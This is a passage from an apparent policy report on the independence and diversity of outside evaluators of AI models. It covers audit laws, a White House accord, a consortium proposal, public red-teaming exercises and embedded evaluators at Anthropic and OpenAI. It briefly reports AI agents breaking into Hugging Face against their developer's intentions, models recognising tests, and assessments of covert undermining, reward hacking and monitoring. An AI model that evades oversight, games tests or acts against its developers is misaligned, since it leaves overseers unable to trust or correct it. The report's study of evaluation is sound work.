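The companies that face these audits had some influence on the rules. According to the radio station Rewind 93.5, lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the contents of the audit after Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and the advocacy group Secure AI raised concerns. They also delayed the law from 2027 to 2028. The final wording doesn't look especially favourable to developers, but none of these groups represents the people a model might harm. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, less than 0.6% of the annual revenue of any company the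 law covers.

### The White House Accord

The Accord is voluntary, and President Trump called it morally binding, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later statements. They agreed to four layers of control:

- Monitoring of what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
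- An internal team that checks the monitoring.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from both the internal team and the outsider.

Mascellino's account of the two-page document doesn't cover what makes an auditor independent or competent, or what the auditor may see. It doesn't mention variety of expertise either. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could mean a large accounting firm that reviews paperwork or a nonprofit such as METR that tests models, and the two would probably find very different things.

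The September text had no dates. In December the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. A company can therefore choose its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will check. The auditors have no deadline to finish.

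The short timetable favours firms that the companies already know. The December deadline came four weeks after the announcement. The public call in the EU Code would stay open for about that long, and the applications would still have to be read afterwards. The companies had known since September that they would need someone, so they could have started looking earlier, but the Accord doesn't require them to advertise.

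In November an auditor of technology companies argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the Accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones on price. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the lack of such rules a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, and both writers would benefit from rules that favour established auditors. But their point about price is sound, because a thorough audit takes more hours than a superficial one, and the customer may prefer the superficial one.

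The Accord also does little to increase scrutiny of the developers that get the least of it from outsiders. Of the five that named no outside tester in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, only xAI signed. The four that did not sign are Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are Chinese, and Mistral, which is French.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and letter

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for third-party evaluations, sets minimum operating conditions for work between evaluators and developers. A small organisation can cite it when a developer offers less. The Forum names three early adopters: Transluce for its mental health evaluation, METR for a report on frontier risks, and SecureBio for its principles. These groups work on different subjects, which is some evidence that one set of terms can serve several disciplines.

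The open letter concerns evaluators who work inside a company, and calls for more than any of the laws do. It proposes that they have the same access as senior employees who assess comparable risks, including private conversations with staff, and that they be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings. The company's right to redact material before publication should last only for a limited time and cover only matters such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators should have funding that continues despite such results.

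Under the second of its five conditions, companies should include "differing viewpoints and areas of expertise" by embedding several organisations "across a range of priority risk areas, each with deep relevant technical expertise". They should also encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees.

Some of this would clearly widen the field. Several organisations are harder to influence than one, and a company that chooses them from different risk areas can't hire only cybersecurity firms. The part about disagreement may matter most, because a single joint report by several evaluators could hide a minority's objection, just as a majority vote in the Google experiments on chatbot safety hid objections that many Black raters shared.

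The last five words of the condition on expertise, however, could exclude some organisations. If *each* organisation needs deep technical expertise, a patients' charity or a trade union can't be embedded on the basis of its members' other knowledge. It could advise an organisation that does qualify, as clinicians advised Transluce, but the technical organisation would decide which advice to take. It also matters who chooses the "priority" risks, because developers would probably pick the ones already in their safety frameworks.

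The letter doesn't define "technical", so a company that prefers familiar evaluators can read the word narrowly. It might have a broad meaning, since psychiatry and labour law are technical subjects too. The signatories include the psychologist Mitch Prinstein and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and neither is likely to have wanted a panel made up entirely of machine learning engineers.

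The condition is reasonable, because an embedded evaluator who can't read the company's code or logs has to rely on employees to explain them, and an employee can leave things out. A better rule might require the embedded group as a whole to have technical expertise. A charity could then send someone without that expertise to work beside METR's engineers, with a say in what they test and the right to publish a dissent.

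The signatories also ask companies to keep expanding access for independent researchers, because embedded evaluators can't meet every need for oversight. This access matters for the diversity of evaluators' backgrounds, since few people can leave a job at a hospital or university to work inside an AI company.

### Government institutes as go-betweens

A government institute can bring in specialists who would have trouble getting an agreement with a developer. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, does this. The institute tests models before release by arrangement with the companies. Subject experts write marking guides for automated tests, score sample answers so that staff can check the automated marks, and question the model themselves. An expert might ask the model for help with each step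 of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets.

The order in which these tests happen affects which experts take part. The institute's plan has three tiers:

| Tier | Main methods | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Methods designed for the particular model, new attacks and some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
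| Elevated | Full expert red teaming and sometimes trials with human participants | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to testing in the next. This saves time before a release, when experts are expensive and deadlines are short. But if the automated tests don't cover a harm, they can't flag it, and the expert who would have recognised it may never see the model. Gaikwad warned of the same weakness in automated red teaming. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that it doesn't know how well the quick tests predict the results of the slower ones.

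The institute chose its subjects partly by how much harm they could cause and partly by where a government has special expertise, mainly in national security. At that time, they included chemical, biological and cyber misuse, AI systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. A team also studied effects on society, including manipulation and whether models give safe advice. So a national institute can study risks other than weapons if its government wants it to. In the 2026 tally, however, developers named the institute only for work on cyberattacks, deception and loss of control.

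The American equivalent is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks. Its position depends heavily on politics. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). A June 2026 order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which companies may choose to join. The clearinghouse creates work for security specialists but not for experts in fields such as sociology.

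Security vetting also limits who can take part in evaluations. To model a risk in detail, an evaluator may need secret information about how a particular group would carry out an attack. Government bodies can use such information, an advantage universities usually lack, but requiring a clearance can keep foreign experts out. A proxy test could get around this by replacing the classified material with something harmless that poses a similar problem. A specialist without clearance could design and run the test, and a vetted colleague could judge how closely it matches the real danger.

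National institutes also answer to their own governments, which have interests of their own. A ministry that hopes to attract AI investment might not welcome a damning report on a company about to build a data centre in its country. The institutes also have little reason to study harms that fall mainly on people in other countries. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science could fill some of these gaps, since its purpose is to build shared methods across borders and languages. The AI Security Institute presents the network's first guidance document, completed in July 2026, as support for the growing number of third-party evaluators. Guidance can help newcomers run tests properly, but they still need access to a model.

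### The proposal for an international consortium

In 2023, before any of these texts existed, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a single international consortium of developers and third-party evaluators to coordinate evaluations. The consortium would decide which evaluations had priority, delegate them to evaluators, accredit those evaluators and protect their independence. It would also produce standards and help coordinate a response when an evaluation revealed a serious danger.

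Part of the argument for the consortium is that it would reduce the number of agreements needed. If 13 evaluators each wanted to test models from nine developers, they would need up to 117 separate agreements (13 × 9). If each organisation dealt only with the consortium, 22 would be enough (13 + 9). Small evaluators would benefit most, because a three-person laboratory can't negotiate with nine companies as METR can.

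Gruetzemacher and colleagues argued that when a field lacks variety, the cause may be barriers to entry, cronyism or the advantages of entering first. In that case, more variety requires a change in the system, such as new funding or independent oversight. They also wanted outsiders to test what models can do, how people use them and how the models affect society.

A central consortium could fill gaps in evaluation that no single company has a reason to fill. If ten of its evaluators worked on cyberattacks and none on concentrated power, it could commission the first study of concentrated power from a team of economists and political scientists, and pair them with an evaluator who already has access to the models. It could also pay evaluators from a common fund, so that nobody's income depended on pleasing the company under test.

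Developers would have to belong to the consortium because they control access to the models, but they would then have a say in choosing and accrediting the people who evaluate them. Established evaluators who joined would have a reason to keep out competitors. The consortium could reduce both problems by letting people from neither group, such as public health officials or consumer organisations, decide on priorities and accreditation, though developers might refuse to join on those terms.

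Gruetzemacher and colleagues intended to consult the people concerned, hold workshops and then look for funding. In 2026, the government network is perhaps the closest thing to the consortium they planned, but developers and private evaluators aren't members.

### Choosing the most lenient evaluator

Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned of races to the bottom. If many evaluators work without coordination, a company can go to the most lenient one, and stricter evaluators lose business until they relax their standards.

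Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of ten evaluators has an independent 80% chance of detecting and reporting the danger. If someone other than the company assigns one evaluator, the company has a 20% chance of a clean report. If the company can quietly try five and publish only the most favourable result, the chance rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If it can try all ten, the chance is 89%.

Adding evaluators therefore makes things worse when the company chooses which results to publish. If all ten published, the probability that all of them missed the danger would be about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰). Real evaluators have overlapping blind spots, so neither figure would be as extreme. But a policy that brings in new evaluators without controlling which results are published could make outside evaluation a weaker check.

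Even without secret trials, a company can learn which evaluators are strict from their published reports. All four texts leave the choice of evaluator to the company. In Illinois, a developer must publish the audit report, with redactions, but can replace a strict auditor the following year. The EU Code requires companies to look for a qualified evaluator but lets them choose among those they find. The signatories of the open letter want protection from retaliation, and having several evaluators at each company would make it harder to rely on one favorable report. But the company would still decide whom to embed.

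A regulator or a consortium could assign evaluators at random from a separate list for each risk, so that a virologist isn't asked to test for cyberattacks. Companies could instead choose their own evaluators but commit to each one for several years and announce every evaluation before it begins. The public would then know if a report never appeared.

### Accreditation and newcomers

Random assignment works only if everyone on the list is competent, so someone has to decide who gets on it. Accreditation does this, and it also sets a minimum standard that evaluators can't fall below to compete on price or leniency. interface wants the AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme that checks competence, independence and integrity. Companies might then trust evaluators they had never heard of, which could help newcomers without industry contacts.

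Accreditation could equally shut newcomers out. A scheme that requires experience of testing frontier models is circular, because evaluators need access to the models to gain that experience, and they need accreditation to get access. Security certificates and application fees cost a small charity about as much as they cost a large consultancy, but the consultancy can spread the cost over many clients.

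A test of skill would be fairer than a test of experience, but it could still exclude useful evaluators. In the worked example about two types of flaw, the outsider found only 18% of all flaws but was a better partner for a security specialist than a second specialist was. An accreditor with a pass mark of 30% would reject that outsider. To avoid this, the accreditor could give candidates a model with known flaws and check which ones each candidate finds that the evaluators already on the list missed.

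It may also be too early to accredit evaluators. In its early account of its work, the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify that a model is safe. Until experts agree on what makes a test sufficient, they will struggle to agree on who is good at testing. They might accredit people who use the same methods as existing evaluators, which would turn those methods into requirements.

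An accreditor could already check evaluators' conflicts of interest and information security, because neither check depends on the state of the science. For subject knowledge, it could rely on existing professional licences, such as those in medicine. Skill in testing models is the hardest to judge, but a provisional licence might help. A newcomer would carry out a first evaluation alongside an accredited team, on a model that is already public, and would get access to unreleased models if the work was good.

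## Case reports of public and expert testing exercises

OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to test GPT-4 in August 2022, when no law or standard specified whom it should invite. Since then, public bodies and nonprofits have brought in people who rarely get to test frontier models, including community college students in Las Vegas, linguists in Singapore and researchers from an American crisis line. Most accounts of these exercises come from their organizers, who had reason to present them favorably.

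### OpenAI's expert red team for GPT-4

OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to test early versions of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. It chose them for their research or work experience in fields where it expected problems, such as cybersecurity, biological risk and disinformation.

One of the experts testing GPT-4 connected it to tools that search the chemical literature, plan a synthesis and check what suppliers sell. Starting from a leukaemia drug, GPT-4 and the tools found alternative compounds for sale. OpenAI pointed out that the same steps might find substitutes for a dangerous compound. A tester with no chemistry training would probably not have known which tools to combine or whether the answer made sense. OpenAI used the experts' work to train GPT-4 to refuse more requests for help in making dangerous chemicals.

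In the model's system card, OpenAI admitted that its choice of testers favoured people with a lot of higher education or industry experience, who typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought their backgrounds had probably affected how they interpreted some risks and probed the model's politics and values. It also expected its approach to favour risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This bias is hard to avoid when recruiting by risk area, because a company can't look for a specialist in a harm it hasn't thought of.

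In 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers on GPT-4o, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. OpenAI then turned the risks they identified into structured measurements, which are easier to repeat than one expert's conversation with a model. By 2026, for GPT-5.5, OpenAI named only organisations as outside testers, and organisations can carry experience from one model to the next.

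### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas hosted a red teaming event for AI models. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it as the first public red teaming of leading companies' models. The organisers, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, expected more than 3,000 people "from all walks of life", including 120 community college students, according to Business Wire's *Generative Red Team Challenge Opens Next Friday at DEF CON 31*.

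Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reported that 2,244 people attended. If all 120 students were among them, they made up about 5% of attendees. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

Each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 set tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, which left less than two and a half minutes per task for anyone who tried them all. At one session per person, contestants spent about 1,870 hours in total. OpenAI's 50 experts would have spent only about 500 hours if each worked the ten hours typical of outside experts at the time. But ten hours would have given each expert time to follow up an odd reply, which a 50-minute session seldom allows.

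The organisers counted more than 17,000 conversations on topics ranging from hacking to misinformation, according to their report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Some failures needed no expertise to produce; for example, one student persuaded a model that 9 + 10 = 21.

People from Humane Intelligence wrote the report with people from Cohere and Google, two of the companies under test. They maintain that their analysis was independent. Before publishing the report, they gave it to their corporate, government and civil society partners for review. The companies therefore saw the findings early, but none appears to have published a list of what it changed as a result.

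Humane Intelligence's researchers called the report on the exercise preliminary and did not regard public red teaming as a substitute for other safety measures, according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024). The exercise covered only text, not pictures, audio or video.

Organizers of later events tried to fix some of its weaknesses. For DEF CON's next challenge, in 2024, they asked participants for evidence of major flaws in one language model instead of single successful tricks, as a winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. That autumn, the US standards agency NIST and Humane Intelligence opened an online exercise to any adult living in the United States, so nobody had to travel to Las Vegas. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled to test three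 models. Participants tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, errors from a travel adviser, and spoilers from a film and television guide.

These tasks suited an open event, because a television fan can judge a spoiler as well as an engineer can. The organisers then picked red teamers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at a security conference in October, where they tested office software from four companies. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom worked for Humane Intelligence, say this produced a team with a broad range of backgrounds and disciplines. That may be true, but individual scores are a poor guide to who would add most to a team. In their short paper, they argue that other countries could copy the approach, but they give no figures for what the participants found.

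### Singapore's multilingual challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, worked with Humane Intelligence to test models for cultural bias in nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), partner institutes in each country helped choose experts in subjects such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Fifty-four of them came to Singapore in November 2024, and another 308 people, from seven countries, took part online in December.

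IMDA describes the invited group as mainly experts in culture and language, not AI. The Japanese team may have been an exception. Its six members came from two universities, a research centre for large language models, Japan's AI safety institute and a deep learning association, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). These affiliations suggest that some of the team already worked on AI, though they don't show what each member studied.

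Before the event, the experts met online for two workshops. Each expert brought at least ten examples of bias from their own country, and the national groups then voted on which types worried them most. Indian participants added caste to the organisers' list, and South Koreans added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age bias in their country often works against the young, because people assume that older people are wiser. The organisers combined the results into four broad types of bias and a fifth category for biases unique to one country.

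The experts tested four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Each country's team tested three of the models, which were given code names. The organisers told red teamers to write as ordinary users would, without hacking tricks. When a red teamer flagged a reply as biased, an annotator decided whether to accept the flag.

Some of the accepted replies would have looked harmless to most outsiders. A Singaporean red teamer asked a model for a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with "relevant names" for each. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. These are typically Chinese, Indian and Malay names, and the red teamer flagged them for matching local stereotypes about each group's vices. The Thai team gave a model a false and insulting explanation of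 a saying about older women, and the model repeated it. Thais often use the saying to describe someone clever or experienced.

The table shows how many of the flagged replies annotators accepted at the November event.

| Type of bias | In English | In a regional language |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 103 of 218 (47.2%) | 245 of 352 (69.6%) |
| Geography or national identity | 88 of 180 (48.9%) | 214 of 330 (64.8%) |
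| Race, religion or ethnicity | 115 of 207 (55.6%) | 190 of 298 (63.8%) |
| Socio-economic status | 67 of 145 (46.2%) | 186 of 281 (66.2%) |
| Biases unique to one country | 35 of 79 (44.3%) | 92 of 119 (77.3%) |
| All | 408 of 829 (49.2%) | 927 of 1,380 (67.2%) |

IMDA concludes that safeguards against cultural bias may be weaker outside English. That is plausible, but the percentages measure how often an annotator agreed with a red teamer who had already objected to a reply, not how often the models gave biased replies. The English and regional replies also had different annotators, with staff linked to IMDA judging the English ones and someone fluent in the language judging each country's regional ones.

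The lower English figures could mean that the safeguards worked better in English, or that staff in Singapore missed insults that an Indian or a Korean would have recognised. The gap is widest, at 33 percentage points, for biases unique to one country, which an annotator from elsewhere would be most likely to miss. This fits the second explanation, although the category includes only 198 replies. IMDA adds that the red teamers' fluency also affected the results.

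Gender bias accounted for the largest share of accepted replies (26.1%), but the red teamers may have looked for it more often, since it accounted for almost the same share of flagged replies (25.8%). Most accepted replies (86.1%) took only one prompt, but the scoring system may have encouraged this by giving three points for succeeding with one prompt and one point for succeeding with three.

IMDA acknowledges other weaknesses. Red teamers used different prompts on each model, so the results can't be used to rank the models. About six experts can't represent a country as varied as India. Some prompts forced a choice, such as which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime, and a model may have picked the first option. Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Annotators were short of time, disliked having to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and disagreed about borderline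 cases. For example, when a man from the Indian state of Bihar wanted help finding a partner, a red teamer objected that the model suggested only cities in Bihar. IMDA thought it might be unfair to penalise that reply, since many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

The developers had agreed to take part, but IMDA's published plans mostly cover its own use of the data. It wanted to turn the prompts into benchmarks and automate more of the testing, because human testers are expensive. A benchmark would let a developer in California check for the prisoner stereotype without hiring a Singaporean, though it has the limits of any fixed list of prompts. IMDA has also continued to hold exercises with people. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports on a new round in which more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks from AI applications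 instead of cultural bias.

### Transluce's mental health evaluation

Transluce asked its clinicians to help define what to look for, not to attack the models. Software simulated the users and scored the replies, so a small number of specialists could affect the scoring of more than a million messages. Their influence depended on how well the software applied their definitions, so Transluce compared its automated judges with human labels.

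One of the 14 behaviours was helping with creative writing that seems to be about the user's own suicide, which is still a problem in recent models. Transluce says "we identified" this behaviour, which could mean the clinicians, its own researchers or both. The clinicians clearly shaped what the test measured, but they may not have discovered its most interesting result.

Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that during the research a friend showed her suicide fiction that Claude had been writing, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann herself might react. If nobody on the team had connected the test with their own lives, it might have classified such a story as ordinary fiction.

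Transluce found that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and were much more likely than older ones to help users reach human support. Apart from banners offering crisis resources, models were not generally safer in their developers' apps than through the programming interface. Transluce could not make this comparison for older models such as GPT-4o, which were no longer available in the apps.

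In responses to Axios, OpenAI spoke of "encouraging progress" and further work, Anthropic said such reports show where its safeguards can improve, and Google said that Gemini continues to improve. None of the three named a specific change it had made because of the evaluation, so their responses would not count as adequate by the standard that Casper and colleagues used.

Another group of clinicians might have designed a different test. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that developers now rely on psychologists and psychiatrists to judge whether replies are safe, but that these experts rarely agree. Three weeks after Transluce published its results, OpenAI argued that most mental health evaluations focus on emergencies and neglect everyday conversations, such as those about stress or a difficult relationship. Transluce's evaluation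 also focuses on crises, so it does not address that gap. Schwettmann hopes to adapt the method to other subjects, possibly including eating disorders and political persuasion, which would need different specialists.

### Comparing the exercises

| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Access before release | Whether others could repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 expert red team | OpenAI chose the fields, and the experts explored them | Yes | Hardly, because the public never got the early versions |
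| DEF CON | The organisers set 21 tasks | Apparently not | The tasks, but not the conditions |
| Singapore | Participants proposed and ranked biases, and the organisers settled the categories | No | Individual prompts, but not a fair comparison of models |
| Transluce | Clinicians helped define the behaviours, and Transluce designed the conversations | No | Mostly, while the models remain available |

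Participants had the most say in Singapore, where the workshops changed the list of biases before testing began. Local knowledge probably mattered most at this stage, as with the Korean study of regional universities. At DEF CON, a community college student who knew about a harm outside the 21 tasks would have earned no points for finding it.

Only experts chosen by OpenAI had access to the model before its release. The exercises with more open recruitment came later, when the public was already using the models. One practical reason is that a company can't easily keep an unreleased model secret if 2,244 people test it at a hacker convention. But this order means that the widest range of testers started work after a serious flaw could already have harmed some users.

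Transluce did the most to make its work repeatable, publishing its simulated users, scoring rules and transcripts. A second group of clinicians could score the same conversations without access to any model and see where their verdicts differ. Nobody can do this with the GPT-4 red team's work, because OpenAI published only selected examples. Researchers could put a prompt from the Singapore exercise to a new model, but they would need to ask several times because a different answer might reflect chance.

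None of the four exercises shows that the testers' varied backgrounds caused the findings, because none had a more uniform comparison group that worked under the same conditions and missed some of them. In Singapore, the experts also had training, a list of situations likely to bring out bias, and a reward for each success. A team of Singaporean engineers with the same help might have found many of the 1,335 accepted replies. They would probably have missed the Thai saying, but nobody knows how many other replies they would have missed.

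In Singapore, annotators accepted 60.8% of the replies that online participants flagged and 60.4% of those that invited experts flagged. These similar rates don't establish that expertise made no difference, because the online participants may have included specialists too, they had 12 days instead of half a day, and some tested in Tamil, which the experts did not. The rates also don't show how many different problems each group found.

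These cases don't show that variety is unhelpful, either. OpenAI's red team for GPT-4o came from 29 countries, yet GPT-4o reinforced delusions or mania far more often than newer models did in Transluce's simulated conversations. A narrower team might have done even worse. The red teamers may also have raised the problem without OpenAI fixing it, or tested versions that behaved differently, since OpenAI updated GPT-4o after its release.

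Organisers of public events could easily ask participants for their occupation at registration, then check whether nurses, students and security professionals succeeded at different tasks. People who choose to attend such an event aren't typical of their professions, so the results would be weaker than those of a controlled study such as STAR. But with 2,000 people working on the same tasks, even this rough comparison would be better evidence than a count of the countries they came from.

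## Case reports of evaluators placed inside AI companies

The people who tested chatbots in Las Vegas and Singapore could see how the models answered, but not how the companies trained or monitored them. In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Gyges quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access". The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow AI development verifiable, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for the other companies.

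Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge on 12 September, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Both pledges came amid a series of incidents in which AI models had acted against their developers' intentions. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Apollo Research argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Models can also sometimes recognise a test, so good behaviour in one is weak evidence of how they behave in real use. An evaluator inside the company can read the records of that use.

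### Anthropic's evaluators

The first organisation Anthropic announced as an embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consultancy rather than an AI safety group. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, states that Accenture will red team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developer intended. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the firm helps businesses and governments use AI, and so understands what happens to models in practice.

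Accenture is also a very large customer of Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that no other company has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In an open letter published the same day as the announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that an embedded evaluator and the company have no other significant business with each other, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

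On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices, and the use of internal tools on much the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, but it decides what falls into them.

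Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. It says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to let evaluators see the information and publish their reasoning and conclusions. It matters who the evaluators are, because the public has to trust their reading of evidence that nobody else can check.

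### METR's report and Anthropic's redactions

The first major result of this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came on 5 November. The evaluators assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve very quickly has less time to notice and fix their problems.

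METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October, so it began before Amodei's public commitment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours at 40 hours a week. The team held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

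METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

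METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't examine that evidence. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

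Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the worry is that AI development is going too fast, it would make no sense to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the same secrets are valuable to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell how many of the redactions protected the public rather than the company's lead.

The redactions also limit the range of people who can contribute. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure about them. Reviewers with different training are especially useful when evidence is ambiguous. Economists have studied for decades how much a new technology raises a research team's output, and an economist might have read the staffing data differently. Outside economists can debate the published index but not the evidence METR found more informative.

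METR had seen much less redaction in an earlier exercise. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The November report covered the pace of Anthropic's research, which is closer to a trade secret, so more redaction was to be expected. Evaluators who get deeper access may often face this problem, because they see the evidence a company least wants to share.

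EconoTimes described Anthropic's redaction right as limited to agreed categories, but according to METR's November report, Anthropic could redact *any* non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. METR may have worked under older terms, since the assessment began two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. A later report under the October terms would show how much the narrower wording helps.

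METR published an awkward conclusion despite the redaction right. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was able to describe every redaction that mattered to that review.

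### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in mid-November. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI said the assessors would get some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what each project needed. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with staff, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. The first assessments all concern alignment and the safeguards on models during training and internal use.

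Apollo Research is to place six people at OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for working against their developer.
- Demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- If a model did reason its way towards it, OpenAI would be able to tell.

This follows the method that Apollo Research had proposed in September in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluator tries to prove them right or wrong. A company can't easily be vague about what it thinks is safe, but evaluators may never look into a harm that nobody has made a claim about. The principles cover only the risk of models covertly undermining their developers, and Apollo presents them as a minimal starting point, so it isn't proposing them for every kind of evaluation.

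METR's first project is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model gets rewards for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run, including looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on a further test of how well OpenAI's monitoring works.

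Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internal workings to help find problems during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but Goodfire is still an odd choice of watchdog because OpenAI has tried to buy it.

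Transluce has the narrowest task and has published the most about its terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without really doing the task.

### How the terms compare

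| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's tests catch misaligned behaviour |
| Time | Eleven weeks, equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | Four months for six people | Six weeks |
| What the company may have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
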